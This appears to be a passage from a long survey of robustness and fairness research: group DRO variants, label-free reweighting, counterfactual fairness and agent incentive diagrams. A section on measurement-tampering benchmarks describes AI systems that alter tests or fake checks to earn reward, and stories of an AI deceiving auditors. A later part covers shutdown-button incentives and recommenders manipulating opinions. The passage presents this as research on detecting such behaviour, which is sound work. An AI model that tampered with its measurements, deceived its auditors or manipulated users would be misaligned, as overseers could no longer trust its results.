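They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters and had a separate, stronger reward model judge the results. At its best point in training, the regret-based method improved the model's answers by 1.43 on that judge's scale. Two ordinary reinforcement-learning methods reached 1.27 and 1.20, and the standard robust method reached 0.79. A simpler version of the regret method reached 1.17, below both ordinary methods, so the gain depends on details such as letting the assumed error grow as the assistant moves away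 from its starting point. The judge was itself a reward model, and the researchers also used a stronger reward model to tune the method, where real developers would need people. The experiment concerns errors in scores, not groups of people, so it supports the objection to group DRO only by analogy.

### Comparing each group with its own best outcome

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) apply a similar benchmark to groups of people in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. They note that limiting the largest group loss doesn't ensure that any other group gets close to its own best result. They draw explicitly on fairness research, including work Roth contributed to on models that seem fair to broad demographic groups but fail smaller subgroups.

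Their setting is one prompt with a fixed list of answers. Each user gets some utility, between 0 and 1, from each answer. The learner never sees these utilities, only one comparison per user and the groups to which the user belongs. It then assigns each user a lottery, meaning a set of probabilities over the answers. For group k, the distortion is

- distortion = W*_k ÷ W_k

where W_k is the group's average utility under the learned policy and W*_k is its average utility under the single lottery that would suit it best. A distortion of 1 means the group does as well as it would with its own best lottery.

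Distortion arises because comparisons record which answer people prefer but not how much they prefer it. Suppose two of three users each get a utility of 0.6 from answer A and 0.5 from answer B, while the third gets 0 from A and 1 from B. A majority picks A, but the average utility is 0.4 for A and 0.67 for B. Always giving A has a distortion of 1.67, the ratio of the two averages.

Brodkey and colleagues bound the distortion with a short argument. They assume that a user with utilities u and v for two answers prefers the first with probability σ(β(u − v)), so a larger β makes choices more consistent. The chance that the first answer wins minus the chance that it loses satisfies

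- 2σ(β(u − v)) − 1 ≤ 2β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½) / β

Suppose training has reached the point where no fixed lottery beats the policy in group k on average. Then the policy wins at least as often as it loses against the group's best lottery. Averaging the inequality over the group gives

- 0 ≤ 2β(W_k/4 − ℓW*_k), so W*_k / W_k ≤ 1/(4ℓ)

The limit is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. The guarantee gets worse as people choose more consistently, because consistent choices reveal less about the strength of a preference. Brodkey and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee a better limit in the worst case.

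The groups overlap, so the learner can't solve a separate problem for each. A 30-year-old woman who works from home, for example, belongs to several groups but can get only one lottery. The GLHF algorithm keeps a lottery and a weight for every group and gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for her groups. After each comparison, it raises the weight of a group's lottery if that lottery would have done better than the mixture. Group DRO instead raises a group's weight when its loss is high, whether or not the group could do better.

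GLHF also differs from Sagawa and colleagues' method by using group membership after training. In CelebA, the aim was to stop gender from affecting predictions of hair color, whereas GLHF may give men and women different answers because their preferences differ. That is easy to defend for matters of taste, but for questions of fact it could mean telling each group what it likes to hear.

The researchers tested GLHF on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. They used six overlapping groups, one containing everyone and the others based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. They turned the ratings into simulated comparisons and held out some ratings to measure utility. In a second test, a language model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing sixteen different personas. The table gives the average distortion for the worst-served group.

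| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning, one lottery for everybody | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| GLHF's algorithm, one lottery for everybody | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Random choice, no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |
| GLHF | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Nash learning looks for a lottery that no other lottery beats in comparisons across the whole population. In the coffee test, both methods that gave everyone the same lottery raised average utility but left the worst-served group worse off than random choice did. GLHF beat random choice by only 0.04, and in tests with very noisy comparisons one version of it did slightly worse. Random choice did badly in the second test partly because two of the six answers were wrong.

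The researchers chose the coffee groups by judgment after looking at a reserved sample of the ratings, so other groupings might show smaller gains. Neither test trained a language model to write answers. Both had a few fixed options, whereas an assistant has a practically unlimited number of possible replies.

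## Finding the failing group without labels

Developers often lack the group labels that group DRO needs. Those who build speech recognizers, for instance, usually have no record of their users' accents. Researchers have tried to protect unlabeled groups using only the examples a model gets wrong.

### Users who leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, studied how a model can get worse over time for a group it already serves poorly. For example, a speech recognizer trained to minimize its average error makes more mistakes on uncommon accents. Some people with those accents stop using it, so the next version learns from fewer of their recordings and works even worse for them.

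Their model tracks the expected size of each group from one round of training to the next:

- users next round = users this round × ν(loss) + new users

Here ν(loss) is the fraction of users who stay, which falls as the group's loss rises.

In one example, the right answer is −1 for everyone in group 1 and 1 for everyone in group 2. The model predicts the same number θ for everyone, and a user's loss is the squared distance between θ and the right answer. Each round, a fraction e^(−loss) of each group's users stay. With 1,000 users in each group, the average loss is lowest at θ = 0, where both groups have a loss of 1. If 632 new users join each group per round, each group stays at about 1,000 users.

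Suppose the groups happen to have 990 and 1,010 users instead. The best θ moves to 0.01, the losses become 1.02 and 0.98, and the next round has about 989 and 1,011 users. The gap has grown from 20 to 22, and it keeps growing until θ reaches 1 and the model serves only group 2.

### Guarding every group above a minimum size

To prevent this, Hashimoto and colleagues minimize the worst loss over all reweightings of the users that stay within a set distance of the real population:

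- minimize over θ: the maximum of E_Q[loss] over all Q with χ²(Q, P) ≤ r
- χ²(Q, P) = the average over P of (Q/P − 1)²
- r = (1/α_min − 1)²

P is the distribution of all users, Q is a reweighted version of it, and α_min is the share of the smallest group that the developer wants to protect. The developer has to choose α_min but doesn't need to know who is in the group.

The formula for r works because a group can be treated as a reweighting of the whole population. Take a group that makes up 10% of users. Counting each member 10 times and everyone else 0 times gives a population consisting only of this group. The values of (Q/P − 1)² are then 81 for members and 1 for everyone else, so their average is at most (1/0.1 − 1)² = 81, and the group lies within the radius. The worst-case loss is therefore at least as high as this group's loss, so lowering the worst-case loss lowers the upper bound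 on the group's loss.

The actual average in this example is 0.1 × 81 + 0.9 × 1 = 9, far below 81. The guarantee is valid but loose, because the larger radius also allows reweightings more extreme than any group of that size could produce.

In practice, developers can choose a threshold η and minimize the average of (loss − η)², counting only examples with a loss above η. If η is 0.5, an example with a loss of 0.4 has no influence on training, and the gradient of an example with a loss of 1.5 gets twice the weight of one with a loss of 1.0.

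Hashimoto and colleagues first tested the method on two simulated groups of equal initial size. A single rule could classify both accurately, but the best rule for either group alone was right only half the time on the other. In most runs with ordinary training, one group shrank and accuracy on it collapsed after about 300 rounds. With the robust objective, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

The second test used an autocomplete system for tweets in the two dialects that Elazar and Goldberg studied. The researchers trained models with different shares of African-American English and had 1,000 online workers use them to retype tweets. Each worker rated the system from 1 to 5 and said whether they would keep using it. The researchers used these answers to simulate many rounds of training. For the minority dialect, the robust objective raised median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 and retention from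 70% to 85%, with a slight loss for the other dialect. These results are only indirect evidence of the feedback loop, because the researchers assigned workers a dialect instead of having them write in their own and did not observe whether they stopped using the system.

Hashimoto and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminal justice or admissions. The examples it protects may not match the demographic groups that have suffered discrimination.

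### Neglected people and wrong labels

A high loss can also mean that an example's label is wrong. Suppose 5% of examples come from a neglected group and have a loss of 1, while another 5% are mislabeled and have a loss of 3. With η at 0.5, each mislabeled example contributes 6.25 to the robust objective, and each example from the neglected group contributes 0.25. Training would therefore concentrate on fitting the errors. Hashimoto and colleagues acknowledge that high-loss examples planted by an adversary can easily resemble a minority group.

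Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, proposed a way to tell the two apart. Members of a neglected group usually have something in common that a simple rule can pick out, whereas random labeling errors do not. Their method, adversarially reweighted learning (ARL), trains the main model against an adversary that sees each example's features and label and gives it a score f between 0 and 1. The scores become weights:

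- weight of example i = 1 + n × fᵢ / Σ f

where n is the number of examples. If four examples have scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.4 and 3.8. The adversary tries to raise the weighted loss and the main model tries to lower it. In their experiments the adversary was linear, so it could raise the weight of whole regions of the data but could not single out scattered errors.

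The adversary has no data on race or sex, but it can use proxies for them, like ZIP code in the loan example, to find the group the model is failing.

The table shows the AUROC for the worst-served group on three datasets, used to predict income, law school admission and reoffending. The third column shows results for Hashimoto and colleagues' method, tuned for the best overall AUROC.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Robust objective | ARL |
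|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC (law school) | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

ARL's gains over ordinary training are small, and on COMPAS it did slightly worse. A linear model could predict race from the other COMPAS data only 61% of the time, compared with 90% on Adult and 94% on LSAC, so the adversary had less information about group membership. Lahoti and colleagues also suspect that the reoffending labels are noisy. When they deliberately flipped labels in the Adult data, both robust methods got worse. The older method dropped sharply once the share of wrong labels passed 20%, the size of the smallest group it was set to protect.

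ARL partly learned to give more weight to the less common label, which is simpler than finding groups. Only 23% of people in the Adult data have a high income, and ARL gave high weights to all of them, including those the model already classified correctly.

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea of a group that a simple rule can pick out, and used it to define a fairness criterion called multicalibration. A lender's predictions are calibrated for a group if, among the members given a 60% chance of repaying, about 60% repay. A lender can meet this standard unfairly by giving everyone in a poor neighborhood the neighborhood's average repayment rate, which hurts residents who are very likely to repay. Multicalibration requires calibration within every sufficiently large group that a chosen family of rules can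 define, such as all combinations of four attributes. If residents with steady jobs repay 90% of the time and some rule in the family identifies them, the lender can no longer give them all 60%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that developers can adjust any predictor to meet the criterion without making it less accurate overall.

### Inferring the environments

Creager and colleagues drew on this fairness work, including ARL, to solve a problem in robustness. Invariant learning compares training data from several environments, such as different hospitals, and looks for features that predict the label equally well in all of them. It normally needs someone to say which environment each example came from. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL) works this out from the mistakes of an ordinary model, in three steps:

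1. Train a reference model in the usual way and freeze it.
2. Split the training examples into two environments so that the reference model's representation means something as different as possible in each. Each example starts with a probability of belonging to either environment, and the method adjusts these probabilities to increase the violation of invariance.
3. Train a new model to be invariant across the two environments, or use them as the groups in group DRO.

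In the colored-digits dataset, color matches the training labels more often than shape does, so the reference model relies on color. The split that most violates invariance puts all digits whose color matches their label in one environment and the rest in another. Color then predicts the label perfectly in the first environment and is always wrong in the second. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in both, so a model that has to treat the environments alike will use shape.

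The penalty measures the violation in step 2 by how quickly the loss in each environment would change if the model's output were rescaled. With the split above, a model that uses color could lower its loss in the first environment by becoming more confident and in the second by becoming less confident. No single scale suits both, so the penalty is large.

The table's last column shows methods that had access to the true groups or to environments chosen by the dataset's designers. CivilComments is a set of online comments that a model must classify as toxic or not, and its groups depend on which demographic identities a comment mentions.

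| Test | Ordinary training | EIIL | Known groups or environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored digits, test accuracy | 13.8% | 68.4% | 65.5% |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 60.3% | 78.7% | 84.6% |
| CivilComments, worst group | 61.6% | 67.0% | 69.8% |

On the digits, EIIL did slightly better than training on the designers' environments, in which color matched the label 80% and 90% of the time. The inferred environments differ much more in how often color matches the label, which makes it easier to detect that color is unreliable. A model using shape alone can score at most 75%.

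The researchers also altered the Adult data so that race and sex predicted income in training, but the relationship was reversed in the test data. Ordinary training scored 31.1%, ARL 61.3% and EIIL 78.8%. ARL is trained to have a low loss on every identifiable part of the training data, which doesn't directly discourage it from using a feature that works there but fails elsewhere.

Creager's doctoral thesis, *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data* (2023), also covers both fairness and robustness. It has a chapter on using adversarial training to hide demographic attributes, followed by one on environment inference.

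### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, use an ordinary model's mistakes in a simpler way. They train a model briefly, collect the training examples it gets wrong, and then train a second model on data in which those examples appear many times. The first run has to be short because a model trained for long enough would fit every example and leave no mistakes to collect.

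On Waterbirds, the mistakes included 87.5% of the 56 water birds on land. These birds made up 19.1% of the mistakes but only 1.2% of the training data. Replacing each mistake with a random image from the same group lowered the final worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, so the method works by finding the right mixture of groups, not particular images.

The table gives worst-group accuracy. The third column shows results for a method that minimizes the loss on the fraction of examples with the highest current loss, an objective closely related to that of Hashimoto and colleagues.

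| Dataset | Ordinary training | Highest-loss fraction | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6% | 75.9% | 86.7% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 47.2% | 64.4% | 81.1% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 67.9% | 68.0% | 72.6% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 57.4% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 69.9% |

Both methods in the middle columns emphasize examples with high loss. Just Train Twice selects these examples once and keeps them fixed, while the other method selects them again at every step. On Waterbirds, the other method's selection sometimes included as few as 20% of the water birds on land. When Liu and colleagues changed Just Train Twice to select a new set of mistakes every 10 passes through the data, its worst-group accuracy fell to 77.1%.

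Just Train Twice and EIIL are hard to compare directly because ordinary training scored 72.6% on Waterbirds in one paper and 60.3% in the other. Measured against the baselines in its own paper, each method closed about three quarters of the gap between ordinary training and group DRO on Waterbirds. On CivilComments, Just Train Twice closed 95% of the gap and EIIL closed 66%.

Some of this improvement may come from balancing the labels. Liu and colleagues note that balancing toxic and non-toxic comments does about as well as group DRO on CivilComments. *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness* (2022) also cites a study in which balancing the classes before ordinary training improved group robustness.

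Both methods still need some group labels. Liu and colleagues used a small labeled validation set to choose settings such as the length of the first training run. When they chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, both lower than with ordinary training. The labeled set can be small, though. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was still 86.9% with 119 labeled images, but it fell to 76.0% with half as many. A developer therefore still has to know which groups might fail, even if only a few examples need labels.

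### Detecting tampered measurements

AI developers often reward a system according to measurements because they can't directly observe the outcome they want. For example, a coding system might earn its reward when its program passes a set of tests. A capable system could learn to alter the tests instead of writing a correct program. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for studying how to detect such tampering.

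In the simplest dataset, each example is a short program in which a robber and a protector act on a vault that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check whether something in the vault is as shiny as a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". In a real positive, all three checks pass and the diamond is still in the vault. In a fake positive, the robber takes the diamond, but other code makes the checks pass, for example by leaving a hard rock and rewriting the vault's description.

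Each dataset has two parts. In the trusted part, humans understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. In the untrusted part, some positives are fake. A language model first learns to predict the measurements on both parts. The detector then has to score real positives above fake ones without seeing any true labels for the untrusted part.

Like a spurious feature, the measurements are a proxy that usually agrees with the truth, and the detector must learn to separate the two. But in Waterbirds, the 56 water birds on land have correct labels, so a model that relies on the background gets them wrong. In the vault dataset, the measurements are the only labels, so a model is correct by those labels when it predicts that a fake positive will pass all its checks. Just Train Twice would therefore have no mistakes to collect, and group DRO would have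 no group to upweight.

However, tampering can leave other evidence. If the robber takes the diamond but fakes only two of the checks, the third fails, and the disagreement shows that something is wrong. In one technique, Roger and colleagues train a probe to distinguish untrusted examples with inconsistent measurements from trusted examples, hoping it will also react to successful tampering.

Another technique borrows from concept erasure. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers. The first is 1 if all the checks pass, the second is 1 if the diamond is there, and each is 0 otherwise. The two numbers are always equal in the trusted part, so a probe trained there could rely on the first and score real and fake positives alike. In the untrusted part, 80% of the positives are real, so the average is (1, 0.8) when all the checks pass and (0, 0) when they don't. The researchers project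 out the difference between these averages, citing LEACE for the result that this removes all linear information about whether the checks passed. Along the only remaining direction, (−0.8, 1), real positives score 0.2, examples that fail the checks score 0, and fake positives score −0.8. A probe trained on the trusted part will learn that a higher score means a diamond, so it will rank real positives above fake ones.

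The results varied by dataset. On the vault dataset, four techniques clearly beat simple baselines. Roger and colleagues write in one place that none of the four came close to a probe trained with the true labels, and in another that all of them did. On stories about an AI that might deceive its auditors, the probe for inconsistent measurements did best but was far from perfect. On a dataset of programming problems, where a faulty function could pass all its tests, no technique beat the simplest baselines. The researchers suspect that this is partly because the dataset contains no failed tampering attempts, which would leave evidence. They also wrote the tampering into the examples, so they did not test whether the techniques would catch a system trained to avoid detection.

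Roger and colleagues credit the idea to a 2021 report on how to find out what an AI system knows, so fairness research contributed to one of their tools but not the problem.

### When the search fails

These methods depend on the mistakes of an ordinary model, so they can make results worse if that model already uses the right feature. Creager and colleagues showed this by changing how many labels they flipped in the colored digits. With 5% flipped, shape matches the label 95% of the time and color only 85%, so an ordinary model relies on shape and does well. EIIL then looks for a split in which shape is unreliable and trains a new model to ignore it. Just Train Twice would have a similar problem, because a model that uses shape misclassifies the digits with flipped labels. Nothing in the training data shows which of the two features the designers consider spurious. Creager and colleagues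 suggest checking the reference model on validation data that differ from the training data in the way the developer expects real data to.

The search also fails if no example separates the two features, as in the biographies where every professor was a man and every nurse a woman. A model that relies on gender makes no mistakes on this data, so Just Train Twice has none to collect. Gender also predicts the label perfectly in every split, so EIIL can't find an environment that exposes the model's reliance on it. SHIFT worked on this data only because a person judged the model's features.

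## Counterfactual fairness and the incentive to respond to an attribute

People can't tell from a model's mistakes which features it should ignore, so causal methods require them to decide. AI safety researchers have since applied counterfactual fairness, the best-known causal definition of fairness, to agents in order to work out when a training objective rewards unfair decisions.

### The same decision in another group

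Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. To work out what would have happened, they use a causal model, which has observed variables, unobserved background variables U, and an equation for each observed variable. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other features and Ŷ the prediction. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every x, a and y and every other possible value a′,

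- P( Ŷ(A ← a) = y | X = x, A = a ) = P( Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | X = x, A = a )

Here A ← a′ means setting the attribute to a′ and letting the change pass through the equations. Both sides start from the same facts about the actual person.

A simplified version of the earlier loan example shows how to apply the definition. Suppose two groups are equally large, ability averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1 in both, and

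- ZIP score = ability + 2 × group
- repayment = ability

Take an applicant from group 0 with a ZIP score of 1. The calculation has three steps:

1. Infer the background variables from what we know about her. Her ability must be 1 − 2 × 0 = 1.
2. Change her group to 1.
3. Recompute everything that depends on group. Her ZIP score becomes 1 + 2 = 3.

A linear model trained on ZIP score alone predicts 0.5 × ZIP score − 0.5. It predicts 0 for her but would predict 1 if she were in the other group, so it is unfair to her. A model trained on both ZIP score and group predicts ZIP score − 2 × group, which is 1 for her in either group. The lender therefore makes the model fair by giving it the protected attribute, because the model needs it to cancel the effect of group on ZIP score.

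The fair model treats people with the same ZIP score differently. For example, an applicant from group 0 with a score of 3 has an ability of 3, while an applicant from group 1 with the same score has an ability of 1. Counterfactual fairness compares each applicant with the same applicant in another group, rather than with a different applicant.

Adding the attribute doesn't help if group also affects repayment. Suppose repayment = ability + 0.5 × group. The most accurate model would predict half a point more for an applicant in group 1 than for the same applicant in group 0. A counterfactually fair lender has to predict from ability alone and accept larger errors. Kusner and colleagues defend this by arguing that group's effect on repayment may itself come from discrimination. For example, prejudiced employers may turn down qualified people, who then default because they have no job.

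The simplest way to guarantee counterfactual fairness is to predict only from variables that the attribute doesn't affect. It isn't the only way, since the fair model above uses the ZIP score, which the attribute does affect. It is also rarely practical, because few recorded facts about a person are independent of race and sex.

Kusner and colleagues used a survey of 21,790 US law students to predict first-year grades, assuming that race and sex affect both college grades and entrance-exam scores. One of their fair models estimated a hidden variable, the student's knowledge, and predicted first-year grades from that. Another predicted college grades and exam scores from race and sex, then used only the differences between the actual and predicted values. The typical error was 0.929 for the knowledge model and 0.918 for the other fair model, compared with 0.873 for a model that used all the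 data and 0.894 for one that left out race and sex.

The researchers tested the two ordinary models for unfairness by simulating each student's grades and scores under another race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions, but changing sex hardly did. The simulations came from the researchers' own knowledge model, so the result depends on that model's accuracy. Even perfect experimental data would not show which counterfactuals are correct, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data and imply different counterfactuals.

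### Influence that may be legitimate

Counterfactual fairness prohibits every effect of the attribute on a model's decisions. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a smaller share of female graduate applicants than of male ones. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants, and after adjusting for department, women were admitted at a slightly higher rate than men. If gender affects the choice of department, a counterfactually fair admissions model would have to undo that effect, although many people would say the university had done nothing wrong.

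Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, call department choice a resolving variable, meaning one that the attribute affects in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if the graph has a path from the attribute to the decision that doesn't pass through a resolving variable.

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" proves that no criterion based only on observed data, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, can detect unresolved discrimination in general. The proof constructs two causal models that generate the same distribution of observed data, so an auditor without causal assumptions could not tell them apart even with unlimited data. In one model, the attribute affects the best possible prediction only through the resolving variable. In the other, it also affects the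 prediction along paths that bypass that variable.

### Counting only the unfair paths

Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along particular paths that people have judged unfair. Suppose a university has two departments and the following admissions figures:

| | Apply to department 1 | Admitted in department 1 | Admitted in department 2 | Admitted overall |
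|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 75% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
| Women | 25% | 55% | 15% | 25% |

The nested counterfactual Y(a, M(a′)) separates the two paths. It is the outcome if the attribute were a but the intermediate variable M took the value it would have had under a′. Here it describes applicants whom the committee treats as women but who choose departments as men do. Their admission rate would be 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 15% = 45%.

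- Direct effect of gender: 45% − 50% = −5 points
- Effect through department choice: 25% − 45% = −20 points

Together these make up the full gap of 25 points. If department choice is legitimate, only the 5 points count as discrimination.

No formula determines which paths are unfair. Nabi and Shpitser give the example of a physical fitness test, which may be a reasonable requirement for a construction job but not for an accounting job, so the same path from gender through the test to the hiring decision may be fair in one case and unfair in the other. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) still uses their definition and leaves the choice of paths to ethical standards and context.

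To remove an unfair effect, Nabi and Shpitser look for the probability distribution closest to the real data in which the effect lies within chosen limits, usually zero. They then make predictions from that distribution. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, object that this loses information, because the method has to average over every variable on an unfair path. If a company's performance reviews are biased against women, for example, the method ignores the information in each employee's own review.

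Chiappa and Gillam instead correct those variables. Suppose reviews rate women 4 points lower for the same work, and each review point adds half a point to a later project score, so the bias also lowers women's project scores by 2 points. Women may also choose different projects, which the company accepts as a fair reason for different scores. The correction adds 4 points to a woman's review and 2 to her project score, and leaves the effect of project choice alone. The prediction still uses everything else about her work. This arithmetic works because the equations are linear, and they propose neural networks for nonlinear relationships.

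### What the estimates assume

The admissions example took the nested counterfactual for granted, but nobody ever observes an applicant who is a woman to the committee and a man when choosing a department. To estimate it from ordinary records, researchers need the right causal graph and three further assumptions:

- Consistency. A variable has the same effect whether somebody sets its value or the value arises naturally.
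- No unmeasured confounders. Once we account for the background factors on record, no other common cause connects gender, department choice and admission.
- Sequential ignorability. Given those factors, the department that an applicant would choose as a man tells us nothing about whether a particular department would admit her as a woman. No experiment can check this directly, because it concerns one person in two different lives.

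Under these assumptions, the direct effect depends only on observed rates:

- sum over departments m of ( P(admitted | woman, m) − P(admitted | man, m) ) × P(m | man)

In the example, this is −5 × 0.75 + −5 × 0.25 = −5 points, as before.

Confounders can hide discrimination completely. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an employer in a state that forbids discrimination against people with past convictions. Half the applicants are men, and 99% of the men have a conviction, compared with 1% of the women. The employer hires 6% of men with a conviction and 20% of men without one. For women, the rates are 1% and 5%. Overall, it hires 6.0% of applicants with a conviction and 5.2% of those without, which looks fair. But if convictions were assigned at random, the rates would be 3.5% and 12.5%. An analyst needs to know each applicant's gender to calculate these rates.

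An effect is non-identifiable when the observed data don't determine it, which can happen even without hidden confounders. Suppose we regard department choice as a fair influence on admission, but also think it unfairly affects funding, which in turn affects admission. To isolate the unfair path, we would need the same applicant to have chosen a department both as a woman and as a man. *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) calls a variable like department choice in this example a "recanting witness".

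Researchers disagree about what to do next. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a method that puts upper and lower bounds on the effect. Chiappa and Gillam suggest modeling the hidden confounder, which adds assumptions about it. Nabi and Shpitser also accept adding assumptions, but they prefer no correction for now to an improper one that leaves discrimination in place.

### Can anyone set a person's race?

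Measuring the causal effect of race seems to require changing someone's race, and it isn't clear what that change would include. Someone born a different race might also have had different parents, schools and neighborhoods. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that we have to choose which counterfactual worlds to consider, and how close they are to the real one, before counterfactual fairness has a definite meaning.

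Kilbertus and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening on proxies, such as a name or the languages a person speaks at home. A predictor R is free of proxy discrimination based on P if

- P( R | do(P = p) ) = P( R | do(P = p′) ) for all p and p′

where do(P = p) means that somebody sets the proxy to p. Hiring audits test something close to this.

Kusner and colleagues reply that race and sex can still be causes. They treat an intervention on race as shorthand for many smaller interventions, each of which might be possible even if all of them together are not. One example is changing a name, which affects how an employer perceives race.

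I think the proxy version is better for auditing an existing system, since an auditor can carry out the change. But it covers much less. A screener could ignore names and still mark people down for schools they attended because of their race.

### From predictions to agents

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, apply counterfactual fairness to any system that chooses actions to maximize an objective. They start from a causal influence diagram, which is a causal graph with three types of node:

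- Decision nodes are the choices the system makes. Arrows into a decision show what the system observes before choosing.
- Utility nodes are what the system tries to maximize, such as accuracy. No arrows leave them.
- Structure nodes are all other variables, such as an applicant's group or ZIP score.

A policy is a rule for choosing a decision from the observations, possibly with some randomness. An optimal policy has the highest expected utility. A policy responds to a variable if, for some setting of the background factors, changing that variable would change the decision. A variable has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to it.

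A lender who sees only ZIP scores, as in the first loan example, has a response incentive on group. The best prediction depends on the ZIP score, and changing an applicant's group changes her ZIP score. If the lender also sees group, the best prediction is ZIP score − 2 × group, which always equals ability. The response incentive disappears because changing her group no longer changes the prediction.

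The definition of counterfactual fairness carries over almost unchanged, with a decision in place of the prediction and the system's observations in place of X. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in problems with one decision, all optimal policies are counterfactually unfair to an attribute if and only if there is a response incentive on it. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020), an earlier preprint by four of the same researchers, gives an equivalent form that is easier to prove: some optimal policy is fair if and only if there is no response incentive.

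If there is no response incentive, some optimal policy never changes its decision when the attribute changes. The probability of each decision then doesn't change either, so this policy is counterfactually fair.

A policy that uses randomness can be counterfactually fair and still respond to the attribute. For example, a lender could flip a coin for each applicant, approving group 0 on heads and group 1 on tails. Every applicant would have a 50% chance of approval in either group, so the policy is counterfactually fair. But for any particular flip, changing the applicant's group reverses the decision.

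To deal with this, take any fair optimal policy and list the decisions it might make in each situation. An optimal policy randomizes only between equally good decisions, so a new policy that always takes the first decision on the list, in some fixed order, is also optimal. Fairness guarantees that changing the attribute doesn't change the list, so it doesn't change the new policy's decision. This optimal policy doesn't respond to the attribute, so there is no response incentive. ∎

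### Possible and rewarded unfairness

Kusner and colleagues had shown that a prediction can be unfair with respect to an attribute only if a path leads from the attribute to the prediction. The theorem can also be used to tell whether the objective rewards the unfairness. Carey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a hypothetical system that predicts car accidents from marital status and home address. They assume that race affects address, address affects how many accidents get recorded, age affects accidents but not address, and marital status affects neither.

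| Attribute | Could the prediction be unfair? | Could accuracy reward unfairness? |
|---|---|---|
| Age | No, nothing the system sees depends on it | No |
| Marital status | Yes, the system sees it | No, it doesn't help predict accidents |
| Race | Yes, through address | Yes, through address |

A badly trained model could still use marital status, but better training could fix this. With race, better training makes the problem worse, because every optimal policy may be unfair.

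Developers can answer the last column's question from the diagram alone by deleting the arrow to the decision from any observation that can't improve it once the system knows its other observations. If a path still leads from the attribute to the decision, a response incentive is possible. Whether one exists depends on the numbers. In the loan example, the arrows from group and ZIP score both remain, but their effects cancel.

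The result also suggests where to change a system. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that predicts applicants' grades from gender and high school, where race affects which school a student attends and the school affects grades. Removing the high school from the inputs removes the incentive to respond to race, but would presumably make the predictions less accurate. Race would then be useful information, so if another input turned out to correlate with race, the system would have an incentive to use that input.

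In safety research, a response incentive can be desirable. Developers want an AI system to respond to its shutdown button, so they want every optimal policy to depend on the button. The same paper defines an incentive to influence a variable, such as a user's opinions. The next section covers that incentive.

These conclusions depend on the diagram being correct. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, so a tiny gain in accuracy counts as much as a large one. The theorem concerns optimal policies, and a real system may be far from optimal.

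Both papers credit their definition to Kusner and colleagues, and both thank Silvia Chiappa for feedback. Carey and colleagues also discuss the objection by Kilbertus and colleagues that some influence is legitimate, and cite the 2019 version of Chiappa's path-specific paper. Both papers leave a path-specific response incentive to future work.

In the meantime, the preprint suggests a test that doesn't require labeling paths as fair or unfair. The test counts unfairness as rewarded only if there is a response incentive on the attribute and observing the attribute would improve the decision. In the accident example, race adds no useful information once the system has the address, so the system passes. Amazon's résumé models might pass a similar test if the résumés already revealed everything useful about gender.

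## Agents trained with no incentive to manipulate

A response incentive concerns what influences a system's decisions, but safety researchers also worry about the effects of those decisions. For example, a recommender rewarded for each click may do better by showing posts that make people's tastes more predictable, because it can then guess more reliably what they will click on.

Everitt and colleagues call this an instrumental control incentive. They define U(X_d) as the reward the agent would get if decision d affected the reward only by changing a variable X. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if there is some d for which, under every optimal policy, the expected value of U(X_d) differs from the expected reward. They prove that a causal influence diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision through X to the reward.

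For the recommender, the path runs from posts to the user's opinions to clicks. The opinions the user held before using the service also affect clicks, but the posts can't change those, so the recommender has no incentive to control them. It also has no incentive to control a side effect that never affects its reward, even if every optimal policy produces that side effect.

### Delicate variables

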